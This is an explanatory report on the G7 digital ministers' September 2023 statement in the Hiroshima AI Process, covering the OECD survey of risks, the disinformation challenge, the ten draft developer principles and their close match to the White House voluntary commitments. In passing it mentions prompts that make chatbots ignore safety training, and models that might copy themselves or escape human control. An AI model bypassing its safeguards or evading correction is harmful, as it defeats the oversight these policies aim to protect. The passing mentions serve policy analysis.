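# The G7 digital ministers' statement of 7 September 2023 on the Hiroshima AI Process

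## Why did the G7's digital ministers meet in September 2023?

On 7 September 2023 the digital and technology ministers of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met by video and adopted a short statement on advanced artificial intelligence. The document, the G7's *Digital & Tech Ministers' Statement* (2023), belongs to the Hiroshima AI Process, the work on generative and other advanced AI that the G7's leaders had ordered at their summit in Hiroshima that May. In the September statement the ministers endorsed four things to put before those leaders:

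1. a report by the OECD, an intergovernmental research and policy body, on the priority risks, challenges and opportunities of generative AI;
2. work towards international guiding principles for all "AI actors", meaning everyone with a part in an AI system's life, including developers, deployers and users;
3. a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems;
4. project-based cooperation, meaning joint research and practical projects in support of responsible AI tools.

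Only the report was finished, although the ministers also listed ten possible principles for developers.

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or other content in response to a prompt. The best-known example in 2023 was ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, so the same model may underlie a chatbot, a translation tool and a programming assistant. The two categories overlap heavily, but a foundation model can also be used for sorting or prediction without generating any content. The ministers used both terms without defining either. They used the phrase "advanced AI systems" to cover "in particular" these two kinds, but set no threshold of size, computing power or ability for what counts as "advanced".

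### The G7 and the two bodies that worked for it

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them first met in 1975, at Rambouillet in France, to coordinate economic policy after the oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. The group has "no legal existence" and no permanent secretariat, as the French Foreign Ministry explains in *France's action in the G7* (2026).

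The G7 presidency rotates among members each calendar year. The member holding it hosts the leaders' summit, organises the ministerial and technical meetings and supplies the resources for the group's work. The presidency also sets the summit's agenda, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, and ministers and the leaders' envoys, known as sherpas, work out policy initiatives before the leaders meet. Japan held the presidency in 2023 and Italy took over in 2024. Japan therefore had until the end of December to advance its AI initiative while it still controlled the calendar, which probably partly explains the end-of-year deadlines that follow.

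The European Union also takes part in the G7, as what the Council on Foreign Relations calls a "nonenumerated" member. The European Commission, its executive arm, has attended all the working meetings since the Ottawa summit of 1981, but it is not counted among the seven and never chairs the group, according to Internationales Büro, a German office for international research cooperation. The Commission's presence mattered a good deal on AI because in 2023 it was already drafting a binding EU law that would apply in three of the seven countries, France, Germany and Italy.

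The G7 has no staff of its own, so it relied on two outside bodies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that collects data, compares national policies and drafts standards for governments. In May 2019 its members adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders endorsed principles based on them a month later. Fourteen countries and the EU founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) on 15 June 2020 to support responsible AI in keeping with the OECD's principles, according to the OECD policy database's entry *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). In 2023 the G7 assigned policy analysis to the OECD and practical projects to GPAI.

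### From Takasaki to Hiroshima

Japan had put forward a proposal on AI governance at a G7 ministerial meeting in April 2016, and the G7 later counted that discussion among the origins of the OECD's principles. The public's use of AI had changed since then. A timeline of the Hiroshima AI Process by Japan's AI Safety Institute, Japan AISI (2025), starts with the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, followed by the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in under three months, as Kyodo reported in the South China Morning Post's *G7 agree to pursue 'responsible AI' amid rapid spread of ChatGPT use*.

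The ministers held their regular meeting for the year on 29 and 30 April in Takasaki, Japan. Three Japanese ministers chaired it jointly: Kono Taro for digital transformation, Matsumoto Takeaki for internal affairs and communications, and Nishimura Yasutoshi for the economy, trade and industry. AI was one of several agenda items, alongside cross-border data flows, submarine cables, internet governance and competition in digital markets. But the AI paragraphs of the resulting G7 *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) contain most of what the leaders adopted three weeks later. The ministers saw a need to take stock of generative AI "in the near term". They planned further G7 discussions on it, suggested topics, and wanted to draw on the OECD and GPAI.

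They also endorsed an annex, the G7's *Action Plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI* (2023). Interoperability here means that national frameworks stay different in law but share enough technical standards, risk-assessment methods and auditing practices that people working under one can use work done under another. The plan is modest. The ministers resolved to raise awareness of international AI standards and help more people take part in writing them. They would try to hold a workshop on subjects such as risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes. They welcomed work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO (the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural agency) on ways to measure trustworthiness, and they wanted to encourage developing economies to adopt the OECD's principles. The plan mentions generative AI only once, in a sentence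 about future challenges.

The G7 reportedly chose the word "interoperability" as a compromise after Europe strongly resisted a line on consistent AI rules. The Yomiuri Shimbun, a Japanese daily whose report Asia News Network (2023) carried in English, obtained drafts from mid-April in which the G7 countries would aim for such rules. According to the newspaper's sources, Europe apparently feared that Japan and the United States, both wary of regulation, would weaken the common rules and limit the EU's freedom to regulate. Japan then brokered the softer wording. Negotiators had also considered a phrase about assessing AI models under common standards, but it did not reach the final declaration. This account comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources, and the European motive is partly the newspaper's own inference. The published text is consistent with the account, since the ministers accepted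 that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members" and referred only to tools that permit "comparable" assessment, where the draft reportedly had common standards.

At Takasaki, the ministers agreed that AI regulation should be "risk-based", the principle on which the EU was building its own law. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice president, told Reuters that the conclusions showed "we are definitely not alone in this" (*G7 should adopt risk-based AI regulation, ministers say*, The Jakarta Post, 2023). The ministers also agreed on shared aims while leaving each member free to choose its own legal means, and the September statement kept this arrangement nearly unchanged.

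The leaders met in Hiroshima on 19–21 May. Their mandate for the new process takes up two sentences in paragraph 38 of the G7's *Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023), dated 20 May, a long document that opens with Ukraine, nuclear disarmament and the world economy. The leaders told the ministers responsible to set up the Hiroshima AI Process as a G7 working group. It was to be inclusive, to involve the OECD and GPAI, and to hold its discussions on generative AI "by the end of this year". They offered five topics that the discussions could include:

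- governance;
- safeguarding intellectual property rights, including copyright;
- promoting transparency;
- responding to foreign information manipulation, including disinformation;
- responsible use of the technologies.

The leaders' list is the Takasaki list, lightly edited. The ministers had written of disinformation, including foreign information manipulation, and the leaders put foreign information manipulation first. Two edits elsewhere in the paragraph were slightly more revealing. The leaders dropped the ministers' call for "private sector-led" processes for writing technical standards, and added that the development of AI standards should be "respectful of legally binding frameworks". Both changes are consistent with the European position at Takasaki, though the communiqué does not record who asked for them.

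In paragraph 38, the leaders asked only for discussions, not for guiding principles or a code of conduct. By early September, less than four months later, the ministers were promising both. They had also widened the subject from generative AI to "advanced AI systems".

### One hour on 7 September

The September meeting was a planned step towards the end-of-year deadline. According to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert's entry on the *G7 Action Plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI*, Japan's AI Strategy Council, a panel advising the government, published a plan for the Hiroshima AI Process on 4 August under which ministers would receive the summary of an interim report in September. The OECD compiled its report for the ministers in July and August, so they could approve it in early September, in time for the leaders to take it up in the autumn.

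The meeting ran from 20:00 to 21:00 Japan time, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting on Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Japan chaired, and all seven members attended, together with the EU, the OECD and GPAI. If all ten delegations spoke, each had about six minutes. That is too little time to negotiate a text of this kind, so the working group must have settled nearly all of it beforehand. The ministry also describes the meeting as considering the working groups' discussions so far, which supports this reading.

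*Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), a Japanese-language summary by Japan's Cabinet Office, records that the internal affairs minister, Matsumoto, chaired the meeting. The ministry's English record lists only "Japan (Chair)". Matsumoto had been one of three chairs at Takasaki, but he chaired this single-subject meeting alone. His successor as internal affairs minister, Suzuki Junji, chaired the AI discussion when the ministers met again on 1 December to complete the wider policy package, according to the same ministry's *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023).

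Fewer guests took part in September than in the spring. India, Indonesia, Ukraine, the United Nations and the World Bank had all sent representatives to the spring meeting in Takasaki, but the September record lists none of them. It doesn't list UNESCO either, although the ministers named it as a possible partner for joint projects. The ministers wrote several times about reaching out to emerging economies and developing countries, but none were on the call.

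Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications said the aim of the meeting was to discuss "mid-term results", and the Cabinet Office called the statement an interim outcome of the process.

### What kind of document the ministers adopted

The September statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It has no signature or ratification clause, and no government could take another to court over it. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven*, G7 decisions are not legally binding but have considerable political impact, because of the members' combined weight and because other countries and international organisations look to them for guidance.

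No company signed the statement, although the planned principles and code would concern the conduct of AI developers. The parties were ministers, and they promised further work of their own. The G7 text has no provision for monitoring and no penalty for a government or firm that ignores it. Any legal force for the coming principles would have to come from domestic law, and the ministers left each jurisdiction to choose "legal frameworks", "voluntary commitments" or a combination of instruments. The ministers wanted an international text that each government could choose whether and how to apply, so the Japanese ministry's description of the meeting as working "toward forming international rules" should be read with some care.

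Such a statement can put pressure on the group, because ministers who have publicly told their leaders that a code is coming will find it awkward to arrive without one. This pressure is weak, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports the common criticism that the G7 often lacks follow-through. In this case the leaders did take the matter up, and in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) of 30 October they cited the September statement as part of the progress they were building on.

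The trade press saw the code of conduct as the main news. Less than three hours after the call ended, Clark and Newman (2023), in *Artificial intelligence G7 code of conduct to be firmed up*, reported for MLex, a subscription service on regulation, that the ministers had agreed to develop a global code "urgently" and that the proposals would be considered in the fall. The ministers had themselves called the code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". In their headline, Clark and Newman also gave the code a deadline of the end of the year, which the statement does not quite support. The ministers had set that deadline for a broader policy framework, including principles for all AI actors. They gave no date for the developers' code and said only that it would go to the leaders for discussion.

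## What did the OECD report tell the ministers, and what projects followed?

The OECD published *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) on the day the ministers met. The report was the ministers' only finished item, and they cited it by its subtitle, *Towards a G7 Common Understanding on Generative AI*. It is 37 pages long and is based mainly on a questionnaire sent to G7 members.

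### How the OECD compiled the report

*AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), a review for JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation that works on the digital economy, briefly describes how the report was made. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications set up the G7 working group on 30 May, ten days after the leaders asked for it. Its members were the national delegates who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting. They met on 31 May and 5 July. In June, Japan sent the questionnaire to the G7 members and asked the OECD to analyse the replies. The OECD's staff then drafted the report with input from the working group.

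The report has two chapters. In the first, the OECD used its own data to trace how generative AI had developed over time and across countries. In the second, it analysed the replies, and the ministers drew on this chapter when they listed risks and opportunities.

The arrangement was quick, as intended. It also meant that the delegations behind the Takasaki text supplied the input for the report, and the same working group then prepared the meeting that welcomed the report. No company, university or campaign group answered the questionnaire. The ministers seem to have seen this as a gap, since they promised to seek the views of academia, civil society and industry on the same issues. According to 上河辺, the Japanese government planned to collect some of those views at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference that met in Kyoto in October.

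### Which risks the governments named

上河辺 reports that every respondent named disinformation and the related manipulation of opinion as a risk of generative AI. Most also named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy.

On 25 October 2023, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told parliament that disinformation had worried the G7 most and that privacy came third (openparliament.ca, 2023). In another statement that year, also on openparliament.ca, he placed copyright second and added bias and discrimination after privacy. His account is a little imprecise, since he spoke of the OECD canvassing the ministers when Japan had sent the questionnaire to governments. A privacy commissioner also has an obvious reason to mention privacy's place in the top three. Still, his ranking fits the Japanese summary.

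In their statement, the G7 ministers named six areas of concern "amongst others". The table lists them alongside the topics the leaders suggested in May and alongside the questionnaire results as 上河辺 and Dufresne described them.

| Concern | Among the leaders' topics, May | Questionnaire replies, June | Place in the ministers' list, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Yes | Not among the leading risks described | First |
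| Disinformation | Yes | Named by all; ranked first | Second |
| Intellectual property | Yes | Named by most; ranked second | Third |
| Privacy and personal data | No | Named by most; ranked third | Fourth |
| Fairness (bias and discrimination) | No | Listed after privacy | Fifth |
| Security and safety | No | Not among the leading risks described | Last |

Apart from transparency, the ministers' list follows the same order as Dufresne's. They did not call it a ranking, but whoever drafted the sentence probably had the questionnaire results at hand. Transparency differs from the other items because a lack of it does little damage by itself but makes the other problems harder for outsiders to notice and correct. The leaders had put "promoting transparency" on their list in May, which may be why the ministers began with it.

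The high rankings of disinformation and intellectual property are less informative than they look. The leaders had named both topics in May, and their own governments answered the questionnaire a few weeks later. Because it was designed to support the stocktaking the leaders wanted, it would have been odd for those governments to leave the two topics out.

Privacy is the more interesting case because the leaders' list did not include it. Regulators were pressing the issue that same month. On 2 June Japan's data protection authority cautioned OpenAI about how it acquired sensitive personal information and told people what the data was for. On 21 June the G7's data protection authorities adopted a joint statement that developers and providers of generative AI must obey existing law, as 上河辺 also records. These actions gave governments a current example of privacy concerns, though the timing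 doesn't prove that the regulators influenced the replies.

The G7 governments also listed the benefits they hoped for: productivity gains, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. Dufresne mentioned productivity too. The ministers gave no figures for any of these benefits.

### What a survey of governments can and cannot measure

The OECD described its results as a "snapshot in time", indicative of trends in the first half of 2023. Within that limit, asking the members directly was a suitable method, because a group negotiating a common text needs to know which problems all its members already recognise. The members were unanimous about disinformation, so the ministers could write about it without reopening an argument.

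But the survey doesn't measure how likely or how severe a risk is. If eight governments each considered disinformation a moderate problem, and two of them also feared a catastrophic accident, disinformation would rank higher by eight to two, but the count wouldn't show which would do more harm. The sample is also tiny. If all seven members and the EU replied, there were eight answers, and one official's choice could move an item up or down a place.

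Other kinds of evidence come nearer to measuring frequency than the 2023 questionnaire, which collected opinions about events, many of which had not happened yet. A notice for ENS-PSL's *Trust in the age of generative AI*, a conference session in Paris in February 2025, cites the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which had recorded a significant rise in cases of false or misleading content since ChatGPT's release. The monitor counts events, but it has its own bias because it can only count those that come to public notice.

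The rest of the September statement did not closely follow the ranking either. Several of the ten draft principles for developers concern safety measures and security controls, which the ministers had ranked lowest among their concerns. Copyright and data protection ranked near the top of the survey, but the ministers mainly promised to consider them further. So the questionnaire can't have been the main source of the principles.

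### Safety, loss of control and weapons

The ministers' list ends with "security and safety", but the ministers defined neither term. Security could mean protection against cyberattacks carried out with AI, or against theft of an AI model. Safety could cover anything from bad medical advice to a disaster.

Neither loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, nor the use of AI to make weapons appears in the September statement. They are also not among the leading risks that 上河辺 and Dufresne took from the OECD report. The ministers' phrase "amongst others" means that a government may have raised either subject in its reply, but if so, it did not rank high enough for the ministers to pass it on to their leaders.

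Military uses of AI may have been left out because digital ministers have no authority over armed forces and the UN had already taken up the question. The UN Security Council held its first open debate on AI on 18 July, and two days later the UN published a policy brief that recommended multilateral principles for military applications, as 上河辺 notes. These reasons do not explain the omission of private individuals using chatbots to help make weapons, which is much closer to the ministers' subject.

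The OECD's later work suggests how much its findings depended on whom it asked. *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* drew on an expert group instead of a poll of governments. Its ten priority risks include manipulation and disinformation, as in 2023, but also increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks, concentration of power and incidents in critical systems. In its 2024 outlook, the OECD reported that some experts fear humans could lose control of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It added that the plausibility of such a system is disputed, and that others think the subject distracts from nearer risks. The June 2023 questionnaire asked governments for shared priorities, so it would not have brought out much of that disagreement.

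The ministers still kept the OECD report as the first element of their wider policy package in December, and the G7 again described it as a basis for considering future action.

### Research on detecting disinformation

The third part of the September statement covers joint projects in two paragraphs. In the first, the G7 ministers said they planned to promote projects that "could" be undertaken with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO. Their one example, which G7 members had suggested in the OECD report, was research on the technical means of "distinguishing AI-enabled mis/disinformation", including foreign information manipulation. (Misinformation is false content that people spread without meaning to deceive, unlike disinformation, which is deliberate.) The ministers named no lead organisation, budget or date for this research.

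The example combines two tasks that need different tools: finding out whether a machine produced a text or picture, and finding out whether the content is false or misleading. A perfect detector of machine-made content would flag an accurate AI-written weather report and miss a lie typed by a person. The ministers' wording covers both tasks, but they did not say which they wanted first.

A much more definite proposal for identifying machine-generated content had already appeared in a GPAI report in July 2023. Under this proposal, the developer of a foundation model would have to demonstrate a reliable detection mechanism before releasing the model to the public. As 上河辺 describes the idea, a consumer could submit any piece of content and learn whether that particular model had generated it. This would put the burden on the developer, who knows the model best and can build the detector alongside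 it. However, a negative result from one company's detector doesn't rule out that another company's model generated the content, and a propagandist can choose a model whose developer offers no detector. The ministers did not adopt the condition on release. Their draft principles included a softer one on watermarking and similar techniques, and they otherwise left detection to future research.

### The Global Challenge

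In the second paragraph, the ministers welcomed the "Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI", a competition they expected to start later in 2023. The G7 did not create or run it. It originated in a session at an OECD ministerial meeting in December 2022, according to the OECD's *Rebuilding digital trust in the age of AI*. The organisers were already looking for partners in July 2023, two months before the ministers met.

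The OECD designed the challenge with AI Commons, an organisation co-founded by the technologist Amir Banifatemi, and VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology. GPAI, UNESCO, the Inter-American Development Bank and the standards arm of the engineering body IEEE joined them. The OECD's *Call for Partners* presented the project as a response to the G7's encouragement of practical work on disinformation. That is a fair description of the political support, but the idea was older than the Hiroshima AI Process.

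The recruiting flyer, the OECD's *Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2023), sets out three cycles over 24 months:

1. Anyone could answer an open call with an idea for a policy or a technology, and a jury of AI experts would choose which teams went on.
2. The chosen teams would receive resources to build working prototypes, and the jury would select again.
3. The remaining teams would test their prototypes with governments or other organisations and show that they could work at a larger scale. The jury would then name the winners.

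The organisers wanted teams that combined technical, policy and subject knowledge, and they hoped for evidence about "what works and what doesn't" against disinformation. The design is sensible because a pilot with a real public body is a harder test than a demonstration, and staged selection keeps money away from ideas that fail early. But in July 2023 the organisers were still seeking sponsors for the operating budget and prize money, as well as partners to run the competition day to day, so a launch within six months looks optimistic.

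The challenge appears to have been delayed. AI Commons, which co-designed it, wrote in *Trust in the age of Generative AI* that it would be announced in 2024. If the first cycle had begun in late 2023, as the ministers expected, the jury would have named the winners around the end of 2025.

The follow-up was mostly meetings. On 15 November 2024 the OECD hosted the first Digital Trust Convention in Paris, a one-day conference on AI-made fakes and automated accounts. The programme in the OECD's *The Digital Trust Convention* gave the challenge twenty minutes near the end of the day. The OECD also listed a two-hour event called "Global Trust Challenge" in Paris on 10 February 2025, during an international AI summit. The ENS-PSL notice for a session the next morning described a global challenge as already organised and said the panel would discuss how to move it forward, so teams may have submitted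 ideas by then. The second convention met in Montreal in November 2025. According to the programme in Mila's *Digital Trust Convention 2025*, the closing session included a preview of the "next phase" of a "Digital Trust Challenge", apparently the same project under another name.

No result of the competition, such as a winning team, prototype or pilot, can be found as of late 2026. The conventions did produce the Montreal Memorandum of 2025, in which participants set out a shared direction. Their interest had also moved somewhat away from detecting fakes. The main topics for the third convention, scheduled for 4 December 2026 in Paris, include privacy-protecting digital identities for individuals and trusted credentials for AI agents. If forgeries become too good to spot, it may be more practical for real people to prove that they are real.

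In 2023 the organisers of the Global Trust Challenge asked how people could trust what they see and read when AI can fabricate it, the problem every G7 respondent had named. By mid-2026 AI Commons was instead asking when an institution could trust an AI system. Its *What would an AI system have to demonstrate to be trusted?* describes the challenge as a programme to work out what evidence an AI system should have to produce before a hospital, newsroom or government agency relies on it. The plan covers six sectors and includes model contract terms for buyers, pilot deployments and annual public findings. AI Commons was still looking for partners in mid-2026.

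## What did the ministers commit to, and where did their ten draft principles come from?

The ministers promised little about joint projects. They committed more firmly to writing rules of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI, but left the content of those rules open.

### Two sets of principles

The G7 ministers planned two sets of principles, one for AI developers and one for all AI actors. They wrote "we commit to develop" about the developers' principles and code of conduct, but only "we aim by the end of the year" about the wider policy framework, which would include the principles for all AI actors.

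The two sets of principles are easy to confuse because the ministers' wording shifts partway through the text. They first committed to principles for organisations developing advanced AI. Later they committed to principles for organisations "developing, deploying, and using" it, said these would form the basis of a code for developers alone, and listed ten possible principles for development. In the next paragraph they promised to "also" produce principles for deployment and use. Most likely, the developers' principles and code would come first, because the ministers considered the code so urgent, and the rest would follow with the wider framework.

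The ministers "commit" to write principles and a code, but they use weaker language about the content. They "will also continue to consider" copyright and data protection, and the principles "could include but are not limited to" the ten on the list. Read strictly, the ministers could have kept their promise with ten entirely different principles, or with a draft that the leaders discussed and then dropped. They also wanted the framework to be a "living document" that they could update as the technology changed.

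### What the ten principles would ask of a developer

The ministers lettered their draft principles from a to j and gave each a line or two.

Under item a, developers would take "appropriate safety measures" and consider risks to society before they deploy a system. Under item b, they would "endeavor" to find and reduce vulnerabilities after deployment. The ministers did not say what makes a measure appropriate or who judges it. If the developer is the judge, item a requires little more than good faith, but a regulator applying the same words could delay a release. "Vulnerabilities" is equally vague, since it could mean software flaws that let intruders in or prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. It's also unclear how long the duty in item b lasts, and a developer cannot repair copies of a model that the public has already downloaded.

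Three items concern disclosure. Under item c, developers would publish their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, with "sufficient" transparency. The ministers did not say whether that means enough for a customer choosing a product or for a researcher checking a safety claim, who needs far more. Under item d, developers would work towards "responsible" information sharing with one another, governments, civil society and academia. The ministers did not specify what information, so a conference talk might be enough, or a developer might have to warn a government about a dangerous new ability. Under item e, developers would publish risk management plans, including privacy and AI governance policies. The ministers did not set minimum content for these plans or assign anyone to check that developers follow them.

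Item f calls for "robust" security controls against both outside attackers and disloyal staff. Stopping a lone thief costs much less than stopping a foreign intelligence service, so the principle means little until someone specifies which attackers the controls must stop. Under item g, developers would use watermarks (visible or hidden signals in a system's output) or other techniques so that people can recognise AI-generated content. The ministers set no standard for how reliably the technique must work or how well it must survive tampering. They also made no exception for text, although a lasting mark is far harder to hide in a two-line message than in a picture.

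Under item h, developers would "prioritize" research and investment to reduce societal, environmental and safety risks. Under item i, they would also "prioritize" systems that help with problems such as the climate crisis, health and education. A company can't put both first, and the ministers didn't say how to divide a budget between them. Item i is a request to build more AI for good purposes, so it isn't really a safeguard.

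Finally, under item j, developers would help write international technical standards and follow them. Few such standards existed at the time. The legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) note in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that one relevant standard, on how an organisation should manage its AI, came out only in December 2023.

None of the ten draft principles explicitly calls for an outside audit, or for a developer to withhold a system that turns out to be too dangerous.

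### The same list, seven weeks earlier

The ministers' ten draft principles match the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) much more closely than they match the OECD's questionnaire. The White House document sets out eight promises that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made in Washington on 21 July 2023, and each promise has a counterpart among the ministers' ten principles.

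| G7 draft principle | White House commitment | Main difference in the G7 version |
|---|---|---|
| a. Safety measures before release | 1. Internal and external "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave | No mention of testing |
| b. Vulnerabilities after release | 4. Rewards for outsiders who find and report flaws | No mention of outsiders; adds fixing the flaws |
| c. Public reports on abilities and limits | 6. The same, in nearly the same words | No mention of fairness and bias |
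| d. Information sharing | 2. The same, on dangerous abilities and evaded safeguards | No subjects named |
| e. Published risk management plans | None | New item |
| f. Security controls | 3. Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights | No mention of weights |
| g. Ways to identify AI-generated content | 5. The same, for sound and images | Covers all content |
| h. Research on risks | 7. Research on societal risks, including bias and privacy | Adds environmental and safety risks; no mention of bias or privacy |
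| i. AI for the world's greatest challenges | 8. The same | Names education as a challenge |
| j. Technical standards | None | New item |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model.)

Some of the wording is too close to be a coincidence. Both lists include public reports on "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", apart from a comma, and investment in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". The two new items also have precedents in the companies' commitments, which included disclosing safety procedures and working with standards bodies, but only in the explanatory text under other commitments. Item j could easily have come from the G7's own earlier work, though, because the ministers had been promoting international standards since Takasaki.

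More strikingly, the ministers' September statement left out all the specific risks listed in the White House's explanation of red-teaming, although G7 governments knew that text well. Under the White House text, the companies would give significant attention to whether a model makes it easier to develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons, helps with cyberattacks, can control physical systems or can copy itself. The ministers may have wanted to keep the principles short and leave the detail to the code.

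The companies' promises were also narrower because those that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any already on the market, which excluded GPT-4. The G7 set no such threshold for "advanced AI systems."

### Who wrote the G7 list?

The American government openly wanted its commitments to spread. In the fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House said it had consulted twenty governments, including all six other G7 countries, though it did not name the EU. It wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima AI Process. A week later the secretaries of state and commerce, Blinken and Raimondo, wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that the United States would work through that process "to expand and internationalise these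 commitments".

That is strong evidence of intent, but no public record appears to name the person or delegation that drafted the ten items. The working group had a Japanese chair, a post that Iida (2024), in *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI*, lists beside a senior job at the communications ministry. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, published in October, described the finished principles as "jointly developed by the EU with the other G7 members". The September draft also shows a small trace of European editing, since items a and b both contain "placing on the market", a standard term in EU product law that does not appear in the White House commitments. Judging from wording and timing, the most plausible account is that the working group started from the American list, then reordered it, shortened it and added two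 items.

The plan for a code seems to have come from the EU and the United States, while most of the September list resembles what the White House had negotiated with American companies. On 31 May 2023, seven weeks before the White House announcement, Margrethe Vestager said that the EU and the United States were preparing a voluntary AI code of conduct. According to the law firm Covington's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023), the code would cover matters such as risk audits and transparency, and the two sides would present it to the G7 leaders as a joint proposal. Courthouse News reported that Vestager expected a draft within weeks. The Hiroshima working group was only a day old at the time, so two of its participants already wanted a code when its work began. This helps to explain why the ministers promised one even though the leaders had not asked for it in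 Hiroshima.

### Law in Brussels, promises in Washington

After listing the ten principles, the ministers added that jurisdictions "may take a unique approach" to them, whether through law, voluntary commitments or a mixture. They needed a clause like this because the EU and the United States were taking different approaches to regulating AI.

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, with bans on some uses of AI and binding rules for "high-risk" ones. In May 2023 two committees of the European Parliament agreed on amendments that added requirements for providers of foundation models. The law was still under negotiation in September, and Covington's lawyers did not expect it to come into force before 2026. Vestager presented a voluntary code as an interim measure until then.

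The United States had no comparable law. The White House also described its commitments as temporary, "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Five days after the G7 meeting, eight more companies signed up, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again called the commitments a "bridge to government action". EU and US officials thus both treated voluntary promises as a stopgap in 2023, but the EU had a detailed bill near the end of the legislative process, while the Biden administration had only promised to pursue legislation.

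The clause let each side keep its own approach. The EU could treat its AI Act as its way of applying the principles, and the United States could point to the company commitments. Without the clause, the EU might have seemed to accept that a voluntary code was enough, or the United States might have had to promise a law that Congress had not passed.

EU and US approaches to AI regulation have since diverged further. The EU published the final AI Act in July 2024. The administration after Biden's rescinded his executive order on AI, and its later plan to review the security of the most capable models before release is also voluntary. Only the participating companies see the plan's terms, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

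### Is the flexibility a strength?

Habuka and Socol de la Osa make a good case for shared guidance. Most companies that develop advanced AI are based in G7 countries, and each separate set of rules adds to their compliance costs. If governments start from the same guidance, they can refer to it in their own laws or copy parts of it, and a company's work for one regulator is more likely to satisfy another. Even where there is no law, companies can write the guidance into contracts, and a court may consider it when deciding whether a developer was negligent. Japan has already built the later G7 principles into its voluntary guidelines for business.

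Callegari and Alaamer (2025), in *Diverging paths to AI governance*, written for the World Economic Forum, also present the Hiroshima AI Process as common ground between national systems that are drifting apart. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the AI guidelines of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, defer to national law, as the G7 does.

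The objection is that the ministers agreed on wording but let developers' duties differ between countries. If a country has written item c into law, its regulator could fine a developer that publishes nothing about its model's limitations. The same developer would breach no commitment in a country that relies on voluntary commitments, provided it had never signed one. Both governments would have acted consistently with the September statement. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who favour the process, concede much of this. They write that developers still face varying obligations, that users get inconsistent protection, and that the finished code's "lack of specificity" limits its practical use.

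*Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed that the G7 close the gap by adding enough detail to the code for the EU to accept it as a "presumption of conformity". A company following the code would then count as meeting the matching EU requirements unless someone showed otherwise. The paper estimated that the G7 had about eleven months to do this. The proposal would have tied the shared wording to a legal duty, at least in Europe, but it would have required far more precision than the ministers' ten draft principles contain.

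Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Fox News, in comments about the transatlantic code, that governments should make such rules through legal and democratic institutions, not "as a side agreement at a trade meeting". The clause partly addresses this objection because it leaves parliaments free to legislate, but it doesn't help people in countries whose parliaments haven't done so.

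The ministers probably could not have agreed on a joint text in 2023 without the clause. Its drawbacks mainly affect places that choose voluntary commitments, where much depends on whether companies keep them.

### Did the companies keep their White House promises?

On the day the White House announced the AI companies' commitments, PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

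In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure this. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

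The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Every company reported on what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be correct, because with eleven zeros and a top score of two thirds, the average cannot exceed 21%.

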